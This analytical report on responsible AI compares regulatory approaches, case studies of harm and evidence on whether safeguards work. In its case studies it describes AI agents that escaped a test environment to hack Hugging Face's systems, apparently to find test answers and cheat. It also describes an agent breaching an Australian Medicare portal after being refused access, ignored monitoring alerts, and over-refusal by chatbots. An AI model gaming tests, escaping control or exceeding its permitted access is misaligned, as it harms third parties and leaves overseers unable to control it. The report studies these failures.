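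OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No court appears to have ruled on it by early December. The attorney general's later suit does not depend on LASST's standing, so it may be more likely to produce a decision on OpenAI's conduct.

Developers already treat legal claims as a business risk. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in a share-offering document that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". This unpredictability can make a company careful because it cannot budget for the cost, but it can also deter small developers from offering useful products. Compensation comes only after someone has suffered harm.

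### Britain and China

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has preferred to negotiate. In October 2026 it announced that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, had made or promised changes to how they handle British users' data. The changes include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

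These promises differ from those made at the White House because the regulator that obtained them can also enforce an existing law. The ICO is monitoring progress and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It has also opened formal investigations of X and xAI over the Grok chatbot's use of personal data and its potential to create harmful sexual images. Negotiation probably gets results faster than ten court cases would, but the public knows less about what each company agreed to. Data protection law also does not cover every danger, since a model could help someone build a weapon without misusing personal data.

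China has had binding rules for longer. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies whose public services could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The technical standard accompanying the 2023 measures is much more precise than most Western commitments. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions, a limit meant to discourage needless caution.

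A developer can therefore know before launch whether it has passed. Terms such as the EU's "appropriate" accuracy and OpenAI's "sufficient" safeguards are too vague to allow this. But the risks the standard covers include political content that the government wants to suppress, as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a chatbot can fail for discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings accurately. The 2023 measures exempt AI that a company develops or uses internally without offering it to the public in China, so they would not have covered a test like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

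## Harms that followed when safeguards were missing

Courts, inquiries and regulators usually investigate after the harm has occurred, and their findings make it possible to trace what went wrong. The four cases here involve two welfare systems, a chatbot on a social network and a frontier developer's own use of its agents. In each case, somebody skipped or ignored a safeguard, though in some cases it would have prevented only part of the harm.

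### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and reclaims any overpayment later. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax authority, which ran the scheme, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded money that many did not owe. The debts often ran to tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, some of whom lost their homes, jobs or marriages. More than a thousand of their children went into care, although Statistics Netherlands found in 2022 that child protection measures were about as common in comparable families outside the scandal.

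From 2013, the authority used a model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a risk score between 0 and 1. One of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, and many responsible AI policies require this kind of human review. But according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the official was given no explanation of why an application had scored high.

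The worst damage came after the check, when the authority recovered money from parents. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare fees, it took back the whole benefit for the year. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 could have to repay all €10,000. The authority also denied payment plans to parents it suspected, often on thin evidence, of intent or gross negligence.

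Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, warned in a March 2017 memo that it had acted unlawfully towards about 300 parents and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman publicly reached much the same conclusion that August, and a few members of parliament and journalists kept asking questions for two more years. In October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had upheld until then.

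A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month, shortly before an election. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for handling nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways, including in the risk model.

An impact assessment would probably have caught the use of nationality, since anyone asked to justify it in writing would have struggled. A fairness test like the one described earlier would have shown whom the model flagged most often. These safeguards would have changed which parents came under suspicion, but they would have done much less to limit the harm that followed, because the authority would still have demanded the whole benefit back over a small error. Many parents also became victims before the model existed, or through investigations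 of entire childcare agencies. Repayment demands in proportion to the error and an effective appeal process could have prevented most of the damage. Parents did have a right of appeal, but for years the courts sided with the authority.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and did similar damage with much simpler technology. It was meant to find overpaid welfare recipients by comparing what they had told the welfare agency with their tax records.

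Welfare entitlement depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The scheme estimated fortnightly income by dividing the annual figure by 26. Someone who was out of work for the first half of the year and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights would have earned A$26,000 in all, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat the benefits paid in the first half of the year as too high and calculate a debt, even though the person had no income then and was fully entitled to them.

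Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not, the agency used the average. Without the manual work, it could start roughly 20,000 cases a week, about as many as it had previously handled in a year.

A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in wrongly calculated debts from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Many had paid because they assumed the government's figures must be right.

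Government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so the decision helped only the person who had brought the case. Front-line staff also objected. The scheme ended only after a recipient, Deanna Amato, sued in the Federal Court and the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful.

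The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that the proposal put to ministers in 2015 left out the legal problem. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices. By then, the government had agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the Commission's evidence strengthened the claimants' case, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

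The missing safeguard would almost certainly have worked. If officials had followed their lawyers' advice, they would have had to collect the fortnightly figures or ask parliament to change the law. A change in the law could have made the scheme lawful without correcting its debts, so officials also needed to test the formula. Running it on a few hundred people whose fortnightly pay they already knew would have exposed the error within days.

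Robodebt is weak evidence about AI itself, because it used one fixed formula, learned nothing from data and worked exactly as its designers intended. It probably would not count as AI under the EU's AI Act, whose definition excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. More advanced technology might even have helped, for instance by taking each fortnight's pay directly from employers' payroll records.

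Robodebt is better evidence about automated decisions in general than about models that learn from data. Everyone could understand its formula, yet the scheme continued for more than two years after a tribunal member explained in a written ruling why the formula was wrong. Someone disputing a risk score from a model that learned from data would have less information to use in a challenge, as the Dutch parents did. Robodebt also shows how easily an agency can repeat a mistake when nobody has to look at each case, and that risk applies equally to a ranking tool or a chatbot.

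### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own post.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times, using a narrower definition, estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The campaign group did not see users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. Even if only a small fraction did, thousands of people had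 sexual images of themselves posted where strangers could see and copy them.

Grok lacked an effective block on sexualising pictures of real people without their consent. xAI had reasons to expect the problem. In August 2025, consumer groups complained to American regulators about a "spicy" setting in its image generator, and the Midas Project warned that people would use it to digitally undress others. According to Stanford HAI, Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler in July 2025, soon after an update that relaxed its safety filters. CNN reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before the images spread.

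On 9 January 2026, X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which sharply reduced the number of images. The British government called that response insulting to victims. About a week later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and both Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general had opened investigations. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January, and the EU later added a ban on such systems to its AI Act.

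The changes did not fully work. Reuters reporters afterwards asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, in many cases telling it that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 requests and for 29 of 43 in a second round some days later. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests. The reporters made their requests privately in the chatbot, so the results do not show that large numbers of such images were again appearing publicly on X.

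Of the four cases, this is the one in which an ordinary AI safeguard would most clearly have prevented most of the harm. Competitors already had such a safeguard, and xAI cut the number of images within weeks once it chose to. A working filter would probably have prevented the great majority of these images. Some users would have turned to existing "nudify" apps, but those take some effort to find and do not post the result under the victim's own message.

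### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In the fourth case, the AI caused harm by doing something nobody had asked it to do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents were looking for the test's answers so they could cheat.

OpenAI's agents had access to Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, according to The News International's *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?* (2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's later technical report on the damage. The agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other online services and part of OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored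 secrets such as passwords.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. That greatly limited the consequences, because developers elsewhere build products on those files, and altered ones could have spread the damage to companies that did not know about the test.

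Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police. When it told the public on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said they were its own models. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company did not notice until after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). These accounts could both be true if staff saw something odd but did not connect it to Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face had to find the intrusion and begin repairs without OpenAI's help.

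OpenAI had deliberately switched off the protections that stop its released models from carrying out dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. There is a sound reason for this, since a model that refuses to try will seem harmless. But the company could have monitored the agents without making them less willing to attempt the hacking. According to the contents page of OpenAI's technical report, the safeguards used on its released products "would have detected" the incident as unsafe, so OpenAI could probably have used them to raise an alarm without interfering with the test.

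Sabin reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, two weeks before they reached Hugging Face, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. About a month before the alert, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It therefore had monitoring but no firm rule about what had to happen after an alert. A rule that stopped the test after any unauthorised internet access, until someone had explained the access, would probably have prevented the breach, though it would also have caused some false alarms and delay.

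OpenAI also found that it may have trained the agents to behave this way. In some training runs, models were still rewarded when they worked around a broken tool or copied an answer they were not supposed to see. This is a form of the reward hacking described earlier, and a filter on the finished model would not remove its cause.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release.

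A safeguard also hindered the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying hacking commands from a criminal using them. It then used an openly available model from the Chinese developer Z.ai and did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. But the incident shows that a filter can block the people it is supposed to protect, and that developers need a quick way to give those people access.

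### The Medicare portal

A less damaging breach had already happened in June, but it took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it obtained both public and non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

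| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach |
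| 24 September | The prime minister has told the public |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and OpenAI was responsible for 83 of those days. Its security team knew what had happened for at least 29 of them. The company found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, so its slow discovery is easier to excuse than the month of delay that followed. The Australian agency was also slow, and its security staff had not noticed the intrusion in almost three months.

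The direct harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held only combined statistics and no individual's medical data. The information has since become public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government closed the portal and moved the data. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to the headline of Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

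Ministers objected more to the delay and to the agent breaking in without being told to. Marles said that the data had not sat behind "a particularly high fence", but that the agent had climbed it without being asked. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

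Live monitoring of the agent could have cut the delay from months to hours and might have stopped the breach halfway. The breach would not have happened if the agent had given up, or asked its user, when a website refused it access. Better security on the portal would also have protected the files from both the agent and human intruders, but it would not have protected the next website the agent tried.

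### The warnings inside OpenAI

Months before the attacks, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures as a result.

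The newspaper saw the messages, so the account rests on more than anonymous recollection. The warning concerned the same safeguard that later failed, and the stated reason for setting the warning aside was the release schedule, a pressure that staff describe in many of the studies of responsible AI practice. The report cannot establish whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have caught these agents, especially since staff received an alert in June and let the test continue.

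Other warnings concerned security more generally. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites five people who said some staff had complained about the company's security practices since before it launched ChatGPT in 2022. That story followed OpenAI's disclosure in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Independent researchers also told the New York Times that the company had at first disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed staff messages. These complaints are about protecting the company from spies and thieves, which is a different task from containing an AI agent. They support the view that OpenAI neglected security but provide little evidence about whether anyone foresaw the attack on Hugging Face.

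### Counting incidents

Four cases cannot show how common such harm is. Two databases track AI incidents, and both show steep growth. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Its annual total had stayed below 100 until 2022. The monthly count in the OECD's AI incidents monitor peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

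The OECD's monitor found more incidents in one month than the AI Incident Database found in a year because the two collect reports differently. The monitor uses software to gather news reports in many languages. The database relies on human editors to review each submission, which produces better records but favours English-language news and prominent cases. The totals depend heavily on the method, so only the trend within each source means much.

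Even the trend cannot show that AI is becoming more dangerous to use. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents that get recorded

A 55% rise in recorded harms could come from more use, a higher risk per use, or a larger share of harms being recorded. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024 and the share recorded stayed the same, the risk per use would have fallen by about 22%, because 1.55 divided by 2 is 0.78. If use and risk stayed the same and journalists covered AI more, the count would rise with no change in harm. Nobody has a reliable figure for total use, partly because "a use" could mean one question to a chatbot or a month of ranking job applicants.

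The share of harms that gets recorded also varies by type. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will be in the news the same day, but an applicant whom a hiring tool ranks unfairly may never find out. The public did not learn of the Medicare breach for three months. The AI Incident Database adds cases to past years as they emerge, so its latest totals are likely to grow.

Counts also don't reflect the size of each incident. A database could record Robodebt, which had more than 400,000 victims, as a single incident, and count a chatbot's rude reply the same way. The OECD's count peaked in the month of the Grok images, and the heavy coverage of them may have contributed to the peak, though the published total does not show by how much.

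Stanford HAI's survey of businesses provides a partial check, because it measures how many organisations had an incident instead of counting news stories. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% reported one. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Companies could be having more incidents because they use AI more, even if each use is as safe as before, or finding more because they monitor their systems better. The survey also misses harm that companies don't notice or don't want to admit.

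A proper measure of risk would divide the number of incidents by the number of uses for each kind of system, and the law would have to require reporting of both numbers. Aviation authorities can calculate accidents per million flights because they have both. The total harm to society matters as well as the rate. If the risk per use halved while use grew tenfold, there would be five times as much harm.

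### Failures of administration, law or AI?

The four cases involve very different technology, but in each, someone raised the problem well before the harm ended, and outsiders supplied much of the pressure or action that ended it.

| Case | An early warning | What ended the harm | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch benefits | Legal memo, March 2017 | Court ruling, October 2019 | 2 years 7 months |
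| Robodebt | Legal advice, late 2014 | Court case, November 2019 | About 5 years |
| Grok images | Campaigners' complaints, August 2025 | Company changes under public and official pressure, January 2026 | About 5 months |
| Hugging Face | Staff emails, "months before" the attack | Hugging Face's security team, July 2026 | Months |

The people harmed had not chosen the system either. Parents and welfare recipients could not switch to another provider, the women in the photographs could be harmed without using Grok, and Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test. Customer pressure, which pushes some companies towards better practice, was therefore weak in all four cases.

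Some caution about the warnings is necessary because large organisations receive many of them, and after a disaster somebody can nearly always find one that came true. Warnings that proved wrong, or that managers heeded in time, rarely make the news. The legal advice on Robodebt is still strong evidence because it identified the precise defect that later brought down the scheme.

A more basic objection is that these were failures of administration or law, and that AI was incidental. The Royal Commission described Robodebt as a failure of public administration. The Dutch inquiry blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts, and the authority had been ruining families for years before it had a risk model. Even in the Hugging Face case, cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward denies that the agent went rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he says in *The real danger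 in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). On this view, the people who set the task and the limits were at fault.

The objection is right about Robodebt and about most of the Dutch damage. It is a less convincing reason to dismiss responsible AI, because responsible AI is largely administration. It involves deciding who must approve a system, who hears complaints and who can switch it off. An agency that ignores its lawyers fails at the same kind of task as a company that ignores its testers, whatever technology they use.

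But the objection does affect the choice of remedy, and the cases differ in what the same careless managers could have done without AI. Dutch officials could have ruined many of the same families with paper files. Robodebt's managers could have divided incomes by 26 with a calculator, though not 20,000 times a week. People could already fake sexual photographs, but it took skill and time, and a crowd could not have posted millions of them in under two weeks. Ordinary software left running over a weekend would not have started attacking another company to find the answers to a test.

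AI-specific safeguards therefore mattered more in the second pair of cases than in the first. The Australian government could have avoided Robodebt by following its own lawyers' advice, without any AI policy. Legal advice would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment, because that required engineers who watched what the agents did and had the authority to stop the test.

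## Whether responsible AI practices reduce harm

A working filter would probably have prevented most of the Grok images, but that is a judgement made in hindsight about one case. To find out whether a practice generally reduces harm, researchers have to compare similar systems or organisations with and without it.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose 40 retailers use hiring tools from 40 developers. Researchers pick 20 of the retailers at random, have an outside auditor check their tools every six months, and measure the share of qualified women that each of the 40 retailers wrongly turns away. If that share falls from 30% to 20% at the audited retailers and from 30% to 26% at the others, the audits account for six percentage points of the improvement, and the other four would probably have happened anyway. The researchers choose at random because companies that volunteer for audits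 are probably more careful to begin with.

The researchers also have to measure harm. If they counted completed impact assessments or published audits, they would learn only that the retailers had produced those documents.

Studies like this are rare. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments, although they excluded studies that tested a tool without involving industry staff. The reviewers think the field has catalogued enough problems and should start testing remedies in real workplaces.

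It is hard to measure whether responsible AI practices reduce harm, partly because companies hold most of the data and have little reason to share it with someone who might publish a bad result. Companies also tend to adopt several practices at once, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. Elham Tabassi, a measurement specialist at the Brookings Institution, points out that today's evaluation methods come from the physical world, where the thing being measured stays the same, whereas some AI systems behave differently when they are being tested (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*).

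Serious harms may also be too rare to study in trials. In Stanford HAI's survey, 8% of businesses had an AI incident. If a safeguard halved that share, a trial would need about 1,100 businesses to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No trial could be large enough to test whether a safeguard prevents a disaster that might happen once in several decades.

### The Gender Shades audits

The strongest direct evidence comes from two audits of software that classifies people in photographs as men or women. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Two existing collections of test photographs mostly showed lighter-skinned people (80% and 86%), so a product could score well on them while failing on darker faces. The researchers therefore assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament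 from three African and three European countries, with a much more even mix of skin types.

MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project found that all three products it tested did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%. No product's error rate exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

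| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

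All three named companies had released new versions by then. Their products' total error also fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so in this case making the products fairer did not make them less accurate overall.

Publicity may have mattered as much as the test itself. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii could have tested their products on darker-skinned women years earlier. Once the audit named them, customers and journalists could compare them, and none would have wanted to be the last to improve. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not name, could read the same paper from February. Six months later their error rates were still similar to those the named companies had started with, so knowing about the problem was apparently not enough. IBM released its new version only about two weeks after the New York Times covered the study, so it must have started work earlier, when it knew the study would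 be published.

The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved as well. Kairos responded publicly to the first study and seemed to take it seriously. It is also a small company and may have lacked the means to fix its product quickly. The result also depends on how errors are counted. On its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, against 17% in the re-audit, because it counted only answers with a confidence of at least 99%.

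The audits also measured errors rather than harm, and a fix for one task may not work for another. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms on tasks that included checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Such errors can lead to wrongful accusations like those at Rite Aid. IBM tried to remedy the problem by building a more diverse collection of faces, but it created a new one by using photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

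### Audits since then

*Gender Shades* remains a standard example. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), published eight years after the first of these audits, still cites them to show that public scrutiny can lead companies to improve their products.

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic image cropping often favoured white faces over Black ones, and they ran informal public experiments to check. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), Twitter released the code, held a contest for outsiders to find biases in it, and stopped using the algorithm for most image previews. As with *Gender Shades*, the test was public and named the company, but Twitter mostly gave up the tool instead of improving it.

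Remedies for discrimination can also fail. In 2019 Meta settled a discrimination case with the National Fair Housing Alliance and agreed to change how advertisers choose who sees their advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) recounts that a later outside audit found demographic bias in two of Meta's tools despite those changes. Meta has since introduced another system to reduce bias under a further settlement. Before the 2025 study, the only outside check on that system seems to have been a reviewer who received Meta's own compliance reports. Such reports can confirm that a company met the terms of a settlement, but the bias that persisted after the 2019 settlement shows why the results also need to be tested.

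### Testing medical AI before sale

The numbers are larger in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI medical devices through a process that does not require makers to test them prospectively on patients. Some makers do so anyway, or test their devices on past patients' data, so tested devices can be compared with untested ones.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance.

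*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 903 devices. Makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers accounted for other device features. For one typical kind of device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the difference. Hardware seemed to matter more, since makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were purely software.

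The two studies drew on largely the same FDA list, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm because a maker that monitors its products closely may recall more of them. Still, 109 of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which testing on patients' data could plausibly catch. The evidence modestly favours testing before sale. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of whether AI impact assessments or incident reports reduce harm.

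### What businesses report

Businesses are more confident. In Stanford HAI's survey with McKinsey, 36% of respondents said responsible AI policies had improved their operations, and 30% said customers trusted them more. A quarter said the policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, up from 17% a year earlier, while 20% saw no significant effect.

The claim that policies reduced incidents is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey, in which only 8% of organisations reported any incident in either year. Most respondents who credited their policies with a reduction therefore probably had no incidents to reduce, unless they were counting earlier years or mishaps too small to mention elsewhere.

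The answers also come from business leaders judging their own companies' policies, without a comparison group. If sales rose after a company adopted a policy, its leaders may credit the policy even if sales rose for another reason. The survey is reasonable evidence that many leaders do not regret having a policy.

### A lesson from surgery

Hospitals have measured the effect of a simple safety procedure much more thoroughly. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and checking whether they need antibiotics. The team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room.

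In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they soon reported using one in nearly every operation. David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was large enough to make a reduction of more than about a fifth unlikely, whereas the 2009 study had found a reduction of nearly half.

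One explanation is that the Ontario teams marked the checklist complete without having the discussions it calls for. The eight hospitals in the 2009 study had local leaders who introduced the checklist and trained staff to use it, while Ontario's hospitals mainly had to report how often they used it. But the 2009 study had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed to its result. Ontario's death rate was also low to begin with, and the fall in deaths at the richer hospitals in the 2009 study was small enough to be due to chance.

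The comparison suggests that the number of organisations that say they comply with an AI rule is a poor measure of whether it works, since symbolic compliance would produce the same number. A regulator that requires impact assessments should also check whether they change what companies do, for instance by asking how many led a company to alter or delay a product.

The surgical checklist is an imperfect comparison for AI safeguards. Surgical deaths are easy to count, and the checklist reminds teams to take steps already known to be useful, such as giving antibiotics on time. Many AI safeguards lack similar evidence. But every surgical team has to use the checklist properly at every operation, whereas one correction to a face analysis product reaches all its customers at once.

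### What safeguards cost

Even a safeguard that works may do more harm than it prevents. Suppose an AI that reads brain scans would save 200 lives a year, and a trial would delay it by six months. If the AI works, 100 people would die because of the delay. Suppose also that there is a one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw that only the trial would catch. The trial then saves lives on balance only if that flaw would kill more than 900 people before anyone noticed it.

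Regulators have options between delaying a product until it is fully tested and requiring no test. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data, and Ren and colleagues discuss a controlled introduction with closer monitoring. Patients could then benefit while evidence is being collected. Safeguards also do not always cause delay. In the McKinsey survey, 16% of respondents said responsible AI policies had slowed the release of their products, while 19% said the policies had sped it up.

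Safeguards can also block people who mean no harm, as when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its systems. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues asked several chatbots 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. GPT-4 refused about 6%, and it still turned down nearly all the dangerous requests in the same test. Many of Llama 2's mistaken refusals were therefore avoidable and came from a crude safeguard.

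Compliance is a heavier burden for small companies. Stanford HAI reports that 22% of businesses with revenue of at least $30 billion budgeted $50 million or more for responsible AI. For a company that size, $50 million is less than 0.2% of revenue. A start-up with revenue of $10 million that spent $500,000 on lawyers, records and an audit would spend 5% of its revenue.

Some evidence suggests that regulation can reduce competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied which technology suppliers websites used before and after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Websites dropped some suppliers, mostly smaller ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated by a standard measure, which benefited Google and Facebook. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. Lawmakers can limit the problem by exempting small companies,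 as California does for most of its rules on frontier models. Exemptions suit dangers that only the largest developers can create, but they work less well for products such as hiring tools, because a start-up's can be just as unfair as a large company's.

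## How missing safeguards could lead to severe harm to society

A safeguard that costs more than it saves by preventing everyday mistakes may still be worthwhile if it prevents a disaster. The case for responsible AI therefore depends partly on how likely its absence is to harm a whole society.

### How much harm is severe

Harm can be severe because it is very large, hard to reverse, or damaging to institutions that many people depend on. The harm from Robodebt was severe because of its size, although the government later refunded the money. If a developer published a model that could help people build weapons, the harm would be hard to reverse because nobody could recall every copy. Large amounts of forged evidence might leave courts unable to do their work, even if no one was injured.

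California's SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for sudden disasters. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

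- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can easily find elsewhere does not count, nor do lawful activities of the federal government.

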